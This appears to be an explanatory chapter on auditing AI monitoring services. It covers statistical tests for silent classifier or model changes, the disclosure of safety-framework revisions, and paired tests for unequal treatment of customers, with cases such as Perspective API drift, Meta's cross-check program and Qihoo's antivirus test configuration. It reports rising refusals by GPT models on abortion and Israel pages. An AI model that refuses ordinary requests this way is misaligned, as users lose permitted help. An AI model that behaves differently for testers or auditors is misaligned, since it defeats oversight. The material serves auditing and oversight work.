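
### Token-efficient change detection

Chauvin and colleagues' method compares a service's answers with its own earlier answers, so the auditor doesn't need a copy of the model. A model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it picks one. The auditor looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more possible first tokens have almost exactly the same score.

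At temperature zero, a small change to a model usually leaves the same token most likely, so the auditor sees no change in the output. At a border input, where tokens are tied for most likely, tiny rounding differences let the model alternate between them. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, and the model then always gives the same answer.

Chauvin and colleagues make this precise with a signal-to-noise ratio. Let *v* be the amount by which a small change to the model raises each token's score, and *T* the temperature. The squared ratio is proportional to the variance of *v* over the tokens the model might output, divided by *T*². If one token scores clearly higher than the rest, the probability of all the others shrinks exponentially as *T* falls. The variance therefore shrinks faster than *T*², and the ratio goes to zero. If two tokens tie for the highest score, both remain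 possible, so the variance generally stays above zero and the ratio grows without limit.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each border input 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. Later checks sample five border inputs three times each and measure how much the mix has changed.

Three samples from one border input would be weak evidence that the model has changed. Even if it hasn't changed and two answers are still equally likely, all three samples will agree a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five border inputs is about one in a thousand.

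Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on nine open models altered by fine-tuning, deleting some of their internal numbers, or adding random noise. It scored 0.9 at telling changed models from unchanged ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $2.20 a year. A version of Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The method still scored 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning, the smallest amount of fine-tuning they tried.

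About 78% of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one border input. In a separate trial, eight of 53 endpoints changed persistently within 23 days. The search for border inputs failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the auditor couldn't see the first token. Border inputs for one model are almost no help in finding those for another, so the auditor has to search again for each new model.

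### When the service returns only a verdict

These tests analyze text, but a customer of a monitoring service may see only one bit per session, "flagged" or "not flagged". If the service attaches a written explanation to each alert, the auditor has more to compare, though unflagged sessions may still come with no text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) detected changed models from features of their writing, such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. But their method needs a lot of text. They generated 2,000 reviews with each of five OpenAI models, as well as 1,200 news stories and 1,200 tweets.

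When only verdicts are available, Yorke's excess and Gao and colleagues' distance measure the same thing. Suppose the service flags a session with probability *p* in February and *q* in April. Two February runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two April runs with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A February run and an April run disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The cross-month figure minus the average of the two same-month figures is (*p* − *q*)². The string comparison gives twice that, 2(*p* − *q*)², when applied to a one-character answer.

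Because the difference is squared, small shifts add very few disagreements. A session whose chance of a flag falls from 50% to 40% adds one disagreement per 100 comparisons, while a fall from 95% to 5% adds 81.

The rank-based test loses even more, because with only two possible verdicts it can check only whether the service gives the reference model's less probable verdict too often or too rarely.

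The idea behind border inputs applies better here. Suppose a session's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, and a change to the classifier lowers all scores by half a point. The share of runs flagged falls from 50% to 31% for a session whose average score was exactly at the threshold, but only from 99.9% to 99.4% for one that averaged three points above it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the auditor needs roughly 100 runs of the borderline session in each month, but about 2,500 of the higher-scoring one.

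In experiments, too, verdicts change most often near the boundary. When Yorke's judge had no preference between two answers in one run, the outcome changed between other runs 43% of the time. When it had a strong preference, the outcome changed about 5% of the time. Borderline sessions are therefore the most sensitive to a change in the classifier but also the noisiest, so the auditor has to run each one repeatedly in both months.

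The auditor can find such sessions by sending each candidate three times and keeping those that get both verdicts. A session that the service flags half the time will pass this screen 75% of the time. But one that it flags only 5% of the time will pass 14% of the time, so the auditor should run the sessions that pass many more times before relying on them. This will cost far more than Chauvin and colleagues' checks, which used prompts of a single token. If the service considers earlier decisions in a session, as Watcher does, each run must start from the same history.

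A shift in verdicts on borderline sessions may not matter to customers. New hardware could cause one without affecting any clear case, and a silent change, as defined here, must materially alter verdicts. The auditor should therefore investigate further before concluding that a silent change has occurred.

### A test for the March rewrite

In the hypothetical service, the March rewrite made the classifier ignore uploads to large storage providers. Suppose the auditor picks 1,000 of A's sessions at random and runs them through the classifier in February and again in April. Suppose also that 5% of verdicts change at random on any rerun, and that 1% of sessions contain an upload that only the old instruction flags. About 50 verdicts will change at random and about 10 more because of the rewrite. But even without a rewrite, 60 or more would change about one time in twelve, so this result would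 be only weak evidence that the classifier had changed.

A smaller test aimed at uploads works better. The auditor writes 20 sessions in which an agent sends data without permission to a stranger's account with a large storage provider. It also writes 20 control sessions that are identical except that the data goes to an unfamiliar server. It sends every session through twice in each month and compares the first run of February with the first run of April. The results might look like this:

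| Sessions | Verdicts that differ within February | Within April | Between February and April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 uploads to a large provider | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| 20 uploads to an unfamiliar server | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For the large provider, the excess is 85% minus 5%, or 80 percentage points. For the unfamiliar server, it is slightly below zero, so the classifier's treatment of large providers in particular seems to have changed.

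The number of changed verdicts the auditor needs depends on the noise, meaning how often verdicts change when the same session is rerun. If 5% change on a rerun, there is less than a 2% chance that four or more of 20 verdicts will change by accident. If the sessions were so close to the threshold that 40% of verdicts changed on a rerun, the auditor would need 13 changed verdicts for similar confidence. The auditor should therefore use clear breaches for this test and measure the noise on the same sessions.

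If the auditor hasn't thought of cloud storage, a few borderline sessions about other subjects could still reveal that the instruction was rewritten. The model reads the instruction with every session, so their scores may shift too. This is a reasonable guess but not an established result, as Chauvin and colleagues' controlled experiment did not include rewritten instructions.

The test also cannot show who caused the change. The table would look the same if a supplier had updated the model and the service's staff had done nothing. The auditor would have evidence that verdicts changed between two dates, and could then ask the service why.

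### When the old classifier is gone

All these comparisons need verdicts from before the change, which an auditor who starts in April can't collect unless the old classifier still runs somewhere. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) examines what happens when the old classifier no longer runs. Siddiqui had collected 22 retirements of AI models by three companies, and the median time from release to retirement was about 16 months. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but neither rule requires anyone to keep the model running.

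Siddiqui had also asked each of four models to approve or decline 50 cases, running each case three times at temperature zero. Ku reprocessed the saved answers without rerunning the models. Groq, which hosted the models, had recommended replacements for two of them, so Ku could compare each old model's usual decision on a case with its replacement's.

When GPT-OSS 120B replaced Llama 3.3 70B, 19 of the 50 decisions (38%) reversed. Eighteen went from approve to decline and one went the other way. If reversals were equally likely in both directions, a split this lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 times. When GPT-OSS 20B replaced Llama 3.1 8B, 32 decisions (64%) reversed. Ku and Siddiqui put less weight on that result because the old model had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so nearly every reversal had to be from approve to decline.

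Random variation between reruns can't explain these figures, because the decision varied across the three repetitions in only four of 200 model-case combinations. The models' written reasons were much less stable. For the two Llama models, the wording changed in 38 of 100 combinations in which the decision never did. An auditor who compares explanations could therefore mistake a reworded reason for a different verdict.

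An earlier version of the experiment treated different-sized models from the same family as predecessor and successor, which Siddiqui corrected. The old and new models also ran with different settings, and the new models were allowed much longer answers, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the model. Ku chose the replacement comparison after the data existed, and with only 50 cases, the 38% could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%. The figures still show that a recommended replacement can't be presumed to give the same verdicts.

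A monitoring service that depends on other companies' models will eventually have to replace one. Besides announcing the change, the service could run a fixed set of sessions through both models several times before the old one is retired, to show customers which verdicts are likely to change. An independent auditor should keep its own copy of those sessions and verdicts, because nobody may be able to reproduce the old model's verdicts after it is retired.

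## Unannounced changes observed in deployed services

Suppose the invented service flagged 40 of C's 1,000 agent sessions in February and 20 of 1,000 in April. The service may have changed its published rule, it may have changed the classifier but not the rule, or C's agents may have behaved better. C could not tell which of these happened from the drop in alerts alone.

Stored records help an auditor tell these explanations apart. Dated copies of the rule show whether the text changed. To check the classifier, the auditor can rerun the February sessions through the service in April. If the service still flags 40 of them, the fall comes from C's traffic. If it flags 20, the classifier accounts for the whole fall, and if it flags 30, for half. Both of these classifier results hold only if the difference from 40 exceeds the normal variation between runs.

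A company can edit the rule on its website without changing the classifier. In the March rewrite, the service's staff changed the classifier but not the published rule, so copies of the rule from February and April would match.

Researchers have made both comparisons on live services and published policies, though not on a monitoring service.

### Changed texts

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, in which a developer commits to testing its models for dangerous capabilities and states how it will respond to the results. (This is not the Zhu behind the rank-based test.) These frameworks bind the developer, not its customers, but like monitoring rules, they are public promises that their author can rewrite.

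Twelve developers had published such frameworks. Zhu used the developers' own pages, their announcements and Internet Archive captures to identify which versions existed, then stored 43 versions with a hash of each. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strongly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose, or the consequence of a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" was therefore material, unlike rewording that left a commitment equally strong.

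For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn what had changed and in which direction.

| Zhu's code | Change | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models | Changelog gives both phrases |
| Partially announced | Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve | Changelog mentions "adjusting" the schedule but not the direction |
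| Silent | OpenAI replaced a commitment to enable external research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | No mention among twelve changelog items |

Eight of the pairs came with an account of the revision, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. Zhu coded 118 of the changes (30%) as silent and 134 (34%) as partially announced. The developers had clearly identified the remaining 140 (36%). These figures exclude xAI's four revisions because xAI published no account of any of them.

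The 30% figure for silent changes is less certain than the 64% figure for silent and partially announced changes combined. A language model did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Zhu then re-examined the rows where repeat runs of the model disagreed with the existing codes. This lowered the share of silent changes from 53% to 30%, mostly by moving changes into the partially announced group, but lowered the combined share only from 67% to 64%. Both figures also depend on what is counted. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework, and treated a section as announced if any change in it was announced, 20% were silent and 49% were silent or partially announced.

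Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced without a new version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname, an added link or repaired formatting. Zhu judged two differences material, both in one Meta file. Meta had narrowed the framework's scope to exclude models that only matched the most advanced ones, and had changed the trigger for withholding a model. In the same file, Meta had changed an "i.e." to an "e.g.", which turned a complete list into a list of examples. Zhu judged this immaterial, but another reader might disagree. An auditor who compared hashes would have noticed all nine replacements, but would have had to read the files to find the material changes.

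Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for five of its eight revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic's written summaries fully identified only three. However, a redline doesn't show which edits are material, and Anthropic didn't publish one for its largest revision. Its announcement of that revision omitted or only partially described 58 of the 86 material changes.

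Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. If a monitoring service did this for its published rule, customers could see what had changed without comparing the texts. A change like the March rewrite would appear on the list only if the list also covered the classifier's instructions.

### Changed classifiers

The clearest early example of a changed classifier is Perspective API, which scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, with scores above 0.5 commonly treated as toxic. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored about 99,000 short texts that other researchers had scored before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of toxic texts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The texts were identical,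 so changed traffic can't explain the fall, and random variation would not produce such a one-sided shift.

The changes also affected comparisons between AI models. HELM, a benchmark that then covered 37 language models, had stored toxicity results obtained at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same model outputs again in April 2023, only about six months after the benchmark began, the results of 13 models changed, and one model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

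Perspective's operators announced some updates and warned users that scores could also change without notice. Such a warning gives no version or date, so a customer still can't tell which results came from which classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed control set of texts and score it again whenever they add a model.

Researchers who want to repeat the comparison have until 31 December 2026, after which Perspective API will end, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement and documents how heavily researchers came to depend on it.

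Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, did this kind of re-scoring on a regular schedule. They selected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and used a fixed version of each. In the summer of 2025, they sent them every week to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that flags categories such as violence and self-harm. Every two weeks, they also asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model to repeat the pages, and counted refusals. They tested DeepSeek in both English and Chinese.

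Of these systems, the moderation endpoint is the most like a monitoring service. Dai and colleagues report that it stayed constant between public updates, but they also list 92 pages on which its verdict varied between collection dates, possibly because their data included an older version of the endpoint.

The chat models changed more. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic had at most ten pages, so this was a net increase of no more than four refusals. Neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint showed a similar rise. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion, and GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the abortion category soon rose to 30%.

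OpenAI had not announced a change in how it moderated abortion content. Dai and colleagues sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each to check whether the rise was random variation.

| Page | Result in the regular checks | Refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 explicit, 12 indirect |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
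| Skilled worker (an unrelated control) | Not refused | 0 |

A single run can be misleading. In the third row, the model refused the page three times in four, although the regular checks had recorded no refusal. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals of abortion content probably increased. But they ran all the repeats after the rise, so they had no set of 100 runs from August for comparison. If GPT-4.1 had already been refusing a page 30% of the time, two earlier checks would still have had about a 50% chance of recording no refusals.

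Dai and colleagues estimate that running their checks weekly for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300, and that repeating every page enough times to measure random variation could cost 100 times as much. An auditor with a limited budget would do better to send a small set of sessions many times than a large set once.

The auditor also has to keep the measurement method constant. From 15 August, Dai and colleagues tried again with a shortened version whenever a GPT model refused a page as too long, which turned some refusals into successes. Changes in the form of a response can also distort the count. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat a passage about Taiwan, but in April it instead produced its own text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". Dai and colleagues don't count such substitutions as refusals, so the measured refusal rate could fall even though the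 model still isn't repeating the text. Similarly, if a monitoring service moved some alerts into a weekly summary, a customer who counted only alerts would think it had become more lenient.

### What companies disclose about changes

Customers would need fewer tests if companies announced their changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how far AI model providers do this. It defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users see, without public disclosure. A disclosure must link the change to a named version and an effective date. The definition includes undisclosed changes to a safety classifier, even if the underlying model stays the same.

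The Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API and seven hosts that serve models from several developers. It has 29 questions for the nine companies, on subjects such as version names, changelogs, retirement of old models and safety evaluations, and four more for the hosts. One person assigned the scores using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently.

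The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The table gives the results most relevant to detecting a change.

| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Use model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Publish a changelog | 8 |
| Publish quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Document a version that customers can pin, so that it should not change | 5 |
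| State which version each alias currently refers to | 2 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 |
| Name the exact version used in a safety evaluation | 1 |
| Let outsiders verify that the served system is the one evaluated | 0 |
| Link the usage policy to a particular model version | 0 |

An alias is a general name that a company can point at a new model. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. These were not silent updates, but a monitoring service that used the alias would have had to tell its own customers about them.

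A pinned version gives more protection, but the customer still has to trust the provider. The API may return a precise version name, but Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the model, its instructions and its safety classifiers match the system the provider evaluated. Anthropic came closest to offering one with Claude Opus 4.7, which Watcher uses by default for its final call. Anthropic gives the model a fixed identifier and reports that it ran the evaluations on the final released version. An outsider still can't verify that this version is answering a given request.

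Hosts can introduce further differences. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not apply, so models with the same name can behave differently on the two services. Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, which shows that more precise versioning is practical. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

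Contracts may also discourage outsiders from running their own checks. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service of six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, or could be read that way. Cohere prohibits it explicitly, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. Those clauses might not cover an auditor who isn't building a rival product, so counting all six as restrictive is cautious. But Anthropic did enforce such a clause in July 2025, when it revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports named benchmarking among its concerns.

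Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest. One possible condition is that the tester notifies the provider within a set period. In an audit of a monitoring service, the tester should give that notice after the test.

They also propose three triggers for disclosure, to replace vague terms such as "material change":

- A capability trigger applies when a model's test results shift beyond a set threshold, its refusals change significantly, or it gains a dangerous capability. The provider must then evaluate it again.
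- A drift trigger applies when responses to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set threshold. The provider must then update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes part of the deployed system, such as its instructions, a classifier or the routing of requests. The provider must then disclose the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger would cover the March rewrite from the day the service's staff made it, however few verdicts it affected. But outsiders cannot see changes to instructions, so they would depend on the service to report them. They could check for drift themselves by repeatedly sending the service the same set of sessions. To stop companies from tailoring their answers to a known set, Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders private ones. They offer the thresholds only as illustrations,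 and someone would still have to decide how much drift matters to a monitoring service's customers.

### Cause and intent

A change in verdicts doesn't show why it happened. The abortion refusals rose in the week when Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication, and the Israel refusals rose during ceasefire negotiations over Gaza. Dai and colleagues raise the possibility of political pressure but acknowledge that random variation or an unrelated system update could also be responsible. They tracked 52 categories on several systems, so in most weeks they could probably have matched a rise in one of them to something in the news. The rise in Israel refusals is also hard to attribute to a company-wide policy, because GPT-4.1's refusals rose but GPT-5's did not.

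About three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments in the safety frameworks weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers failed to announce 70% of these changes clearly, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Companies may prefer to keep quiet about weaker promises, but Zhu points out that the people who write changelogs may instead be enthusiastic about what they have added and describe it in more detail. The gap almost disappears when only changes that were not announced at all are counted (33% against 30%), so developers differ mainly in how clearly they describe the two kinds of change, rather than in whether they mention them.

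Poor disclosure is even weaker evidence of intent. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score does not show misconduct, since a company may keep careful internal records that it doesn't publish. A low score also doesn't show that the company changed anything.

In the invented service, the staff might have rewritten the March instruction to spare A some false alarms, or to reduce the number of flags that human reviewers had to read. Either motive would produce the same verdicts. The change request and the staff's messages might reveal the motive, but an outside auditor doesn't have them.

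## Comparing how different customers are treated

The invented service has applied a threshold of 8 to B from the start, so an auditor who compared B's verdicts in February and April would find nothing wrong. To find this fault, the auditor has to compare B with another customer. The customers' ordinary alerts are a poor basis for comparison because their agents do different work. A paired test avoids this problem by sending the same sessions through both accounts.

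### Designing the test

The auditor starts with two accounts whose disclosed settings match. They submit each session through both accounts, a few minutes apart at most, so that the classifier is unlikely to be updated in between. They toss a coin to decide which account goes first, because the service may store the first verdict and reuse it, or a human reviewer may remember the session. If the same account always went first, the auditor couldn't tell these effects from a difference in how the two customers are treated.

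To make the test harder to recognise, the auditor can write two wordings of each session and toss another coin to decide which account gets which. The rewording will add random disagreements, but they won't favour either account.

The auditor also needs a second account of the same kind as A's, with the same settings. Comparing these two accounts shows how often verdicts differ when the service has no reason to treat the senders differently.

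Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, used this kind of control to test whether shoppers see different prices for the same product. They recruited 300 people to run searches on 16 retail and travel sites. Whenever a participant searched, the researchers' server sent the same search from two fresh browsers at the same moment and from the same internet address. Any difference between the two fresh browsers had to be noise. If a participant's results differed from a fresh browser's more often than the two fresh browsers' results differed from each other, the researchers attributed the excess to personalisation.

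Hannak and colleagues found some form of personalisation on nine of the sites. On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices, but some of the differences were large. One participant saw a price of $633 for a hotel that both fresh browsers listed at $565. They stress that their method can't attribute any single inconsistency to personalisation, only measure how far the overall rate exceeds the noise.

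Hannak and colleagues couldn't tell from the participants' results why the sites treated people differently, so they created artificial shoppers that differed in one respect at a time, such as their browser, whether they had logged in, or whether they had booked expensive hotels before. Cheaptickets, for example, gave logged-in users lower "members only" prices.

An auditor could also open test accounts that differ only in industry or contract size. But if the service applies the higher threshold to B by name, test accounts won't reveal it, and the auditor will need B's cooperation.

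The tests of AI services described earlier compare a service with a reference model or with its own past behavior, not one account with another. Zhu and colleagues consider a provider that sends only some requests to a substitute model, but in their setup the choice depends on the prompt, not the customer. A provider that can route requests by content could probably also route them by account. The price study shows how to test for this, but it doesn't measure how often AI providers do it.

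### How many sessions the auditor needs

Suppose that 10% of the auditor's test sessions score 6 or above, and 7% score 8 or above. The service will then flag 10% of the test sessions for A and 7% for B.

If the auditor sent separate random sessions through each account, it would need about 1,355 per customer to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The approximate formula for the number per customer is

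*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* and *q* are the two flag rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and those two numbers are the points on the normal curve that correspond to a two-sided risk of 5% and a power of 80%.

If the auditor sends the same sessions through both accounts, about 260 are enough. With separate sessions, A's batch may happen to contain more breaches than B's, and the auditor has to distinguish a gap of three percentage points from that variation. Using the same sessions removes the variation. The comparison then depends only on the 3% of sessions that the service flags for A alone, because it treats both customers the same on the 7% it flags for both and the 90% it flags for neither.

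If the service treated the accounts alike, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that six disagreements would all go the same way is then 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, which is below the 5% limit. With five, the chance is about 6%, so five are not enough. This method is called McNemar's test. If 3% of pairs disagree, the auditor needs about 260 pairs for an 80% chance of seeing at least six disagreements.

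If the auditor knew that the service's verdicts never varied by chance, a single disagreement would be conclusive, and 53 pairs would give an 80% chance of finding one. The auditor needs the other 200 or so pairs because it can't rule out chance variation.

Random flips further increase the number of pairs needed. They go in both directions, so they don't create a gap between the customers, but they make a real gap harder to see. The number needed is roughly 7.85 × *d* / (*p* − *q*)², where *d* is the share of pairs that disagree for any reason. The table keeps the flag rates at 10% and 7% and adds random disagreements.

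| Random disagreements | Flagged for A alone | Flagged for B alone | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | 260 |
| 5% of pairs | 5.5% | 2.5% | 700 |
| 10% of pairs | 8% | 5% | 1,130 |
| 12.6% of pairs | 9.3% | 6.3% | 1,360 |

In the last row, two verdicts on the same session are no more alike than verdicts on two different sessions, so pairing doesn't help. The auditor can tell roughly which row applies from the comparison between A's two accounts.

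### Other explanations for a difference

Even when the disclosed settings match, the auditor has to rule out several legitimate explanations for a one-sided difference before concluding that the service singled out customer B.

| Possible explanation | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Earlier decisions in a session affect later verdicts | Start both accounts from the same history |
| An announced update reaches customers in stages | Ask which version each account is on, and repeat the test when the update is complete |
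| The accounts run on different hardware or in different regions | Compare accounts in the same region |
| A law applies to only one of the customers | Ask the service to name the law and the change it made |
| The service reviews a random sample of traffic | Compare how often it reviews each customer over many sessions |
| The service is running an experiment on some accounts | Test several accounts of each kind |

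Differences in hardware and region can also distort the results of tests of the model. *CertClaim* (2026) notes that when a test compares a service with one reference configuration, an honest provider's change of deployment can look like a different model.

Experiments caused a similar problem in the price study. Expedia and Hotels.com were dividing users into groups and showing some groups more expensive hotels first. The two fresh browsers rarely got the same results on these sites, so Hannak and colleagues couldn't tell from the participants' searches whether the sites also personalised results. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, suggested in Science News' *E-commerce sites personalize search results to maximize profits* (2014) that the experiments may show the sites whether people who see expensive hotels first book them more often.

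If the monitoring service were testing a threshold of 8 on a random half of its accounts, one extra account for A would not be a sufficient control. A quarter of the time, both of A's accounts would fall in one half and B's in the other, and the auditor would see a clear difference between A and B but none between A's accounts. With five accounts of each kind, the chance that they split this way is one in 512. If B has only one account, the auditor can use other customers of B's kind or ask the service for a record of its experiments.

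An experiment that the service hasn't disclosed can count as differential treatment even if it is lawful. The auditor should report the difference in treatment separately from any conclusion about its cause.

### What happens after the classifier's verdict

Even if the classifier flags the same session for A and B, the service can still treat the two customers differently in whether a person reviews the flag, how quickly, and whether the customer gets an alert. The best-documented example of unequal treatment at this stage comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Its cross-check programme, which began in 2013, gives some posts extra review to avoid removing them by mistake.

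The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined Meta's cross-check programme in December 2022. Its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* explains that Meta usually acted straight away when its systems or reviewers found that an ordinary user's post broke the rules. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up while other people reviewed it. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, the lists covered about 660,000 users and entities, such as pages and groups, in October 2021. They included politicians, human rights defenders and high-value advertisers. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add names.

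A listed user's post could go through up to five reviews before Meta acted on it. After the initial finding that the post broke the rules, a regional team reviewed it. If that team agreed, a more specialised team reviewed the post and could apply exceptions that ordinary reviewers couldn't, such as one for newsworthy posts. If any reviewer decided that the post was allowed, it stayed up.

Extra reviews of this kind favour the listed user even if every reviewer is equally strict. Suppose the monitoring service gave B's flags two more reviews than A's, and each reviewer wrongly cleared 10% of real breaches. The extra reviews would remove 19% of the correct flags on B's sessions.

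Meta told the Board that decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for users in the United States. One post had waited 222 days. Posts get most of their views soon after they appear, so removing them late does little good. The Board cites press reports that a footballer posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that the video had 56 million views before Meta removed it. Meta blamed the delay on a review backlog. An alert from a monitoring service would also do little good if it arrived 12 days after an agent had sent the customer's files to a stranger.

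The extra reviews corrected many mistakes. Reviewers reversed between 30% and 90% of the initial findings against listed users over different periods within a year. The Board accepted that Meta needed a way to prevent errors but objected that Meta had chosen whom to protect largely for business reasons. Meta had repeatedly said that the same policies applied to everyone. The Board called this misleading, because only a small share of posts reached reviewers who could apply all the policies.

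The Board also looked at automatic exemptions, which Meta calls "technical corrections". Each one protects a particular user from a particular penalty, and Meta was applying about a thousand a day. Meta admitted that different teams had previously given the same users several exemptions, which together protected them from many kinds of enforcement. It said this was inadvertent. When the Board asked whether listed users also received lighter penalties, Meta replied that it had no statistically significant data.

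Even the Board could not find out exactly who benefited. It repeatedly asked Meta for the main list, but Meta cited its users' privacy and supplied only limited data, without names, almost five months after the first request. An auditor of a monitoring service should therefore get access to any such list before the audit begins.

In March 2023, Meta responded to the Board's 32 recommendations in an update to Clegg's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021). It said it would implement 11 fully and 15 partly, was still assessing one, and would take no further action on five. Meta agreed to eliminate the backlog and to publish each year the number of users with technical corrections. It declined to mark listed accounts publicly, arguing that this would make them targets and encourage abuse of the system. It also declined to publish how many views rule-breaking posts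 gained while awaiting extra review. Meta still doesn't tell users whether they are on a list, so an outsider can't easily compare a listed account with an unlisted one.

To find differences of this kind in a monitoring service, the auditor has to follow each pair of sessions past the classifier, recording whether a person reviewed the flag, when the alert arrived, and whether the customer faced any consequence. Clear breaches work better here than the random sessions in the earlier example, because the service would flag only about 18 of those 260 for both customers. If the service suppressed one in five of B's alerts and none of A's, 40 clear breaches would give the auditor an 84% chance of seeing at least six one-sided disagreements. The auditor can also compare delays on the same sessions. If B's alert arrived later than A's in 30 of 40 pairs, chance alone would be a very unlikely explanation.

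### When the tester gets a different product

A company can also treat the tester differently from all its customers. In 2015, three antivirus testing bodies, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of doing this with its security software, which contained four detection engines. According to the testers' joint statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, every version that Qihoo submitted for testing had an engine from its rival Bitdefender turned on by default and Qihoo's own QVM engine turned off. As far as the testers could determine, the versions generally available to users in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings.

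The testers said the users' settings would give considerably less protection and probably more false alarms. They withdrew the certifications they had given Qihoo that year, as The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) reported.

According to *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, Qihoo first confirmed smaller adjustments, such as directing the software's online lookups to servers nearer the testers, and after several requests also confirmed the difference in engines. But Qihoo said it had explicitly declared the test configuration when it submitted the product, in a reply quoted in a post on MQL5, a website for trading-software developers.

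BetaNews' *Antivirus tool stripped of awards after cheating* (2015) reports that Qihoo also accused two other Chinese companies, Baidu and Tencent, of doing similar things. The testers did find settings in those companies' products that were labelled with the names of test labs, but they found no evidence of a significant advantage, and both companies gave good reasons for the settings. A setting meant for testers is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of cheating.

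Users could switch on the Bitdefender engine themselves, but the testers found that most kept the default settings. Even if Qihoo had told the testers about the configuration, the certificates would still have described a product that most users weren't running.

The antivirus testers could compare the submitted software with the versions Qihoo gave its users. When a monitoring service runs on its operator's own servers, the auditor has no copy of the customers' version to compare. But the auditor can run a paired test between its own account and customer A's. If the verdicts differ, good results on the auditor's account don't show what A receives. The auditor should also keep a dated record, signed by the service, of the settings on each account it tests, to avoid disputes about what the service declared.

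### Pooling customers' results

Customers have to cooperate to run a paired test across their accounts, but few will want to show others their agents' sessions or security alerts. They can instead agree on a set of invented sessions. Each customer sends these through its own account and gives the auditor the verdicts and the times of any alerts, which reveal nothing about its real traffic.

The customers must report the verdict on each session. If customer A reports only that the service flagged 10% of the sessions and customer B reports only that it flagged 7%, the auditor can't tell which verdicts differed. The auditor then loses the advantage of pairing and again needs about 1,355 sessions per customer.

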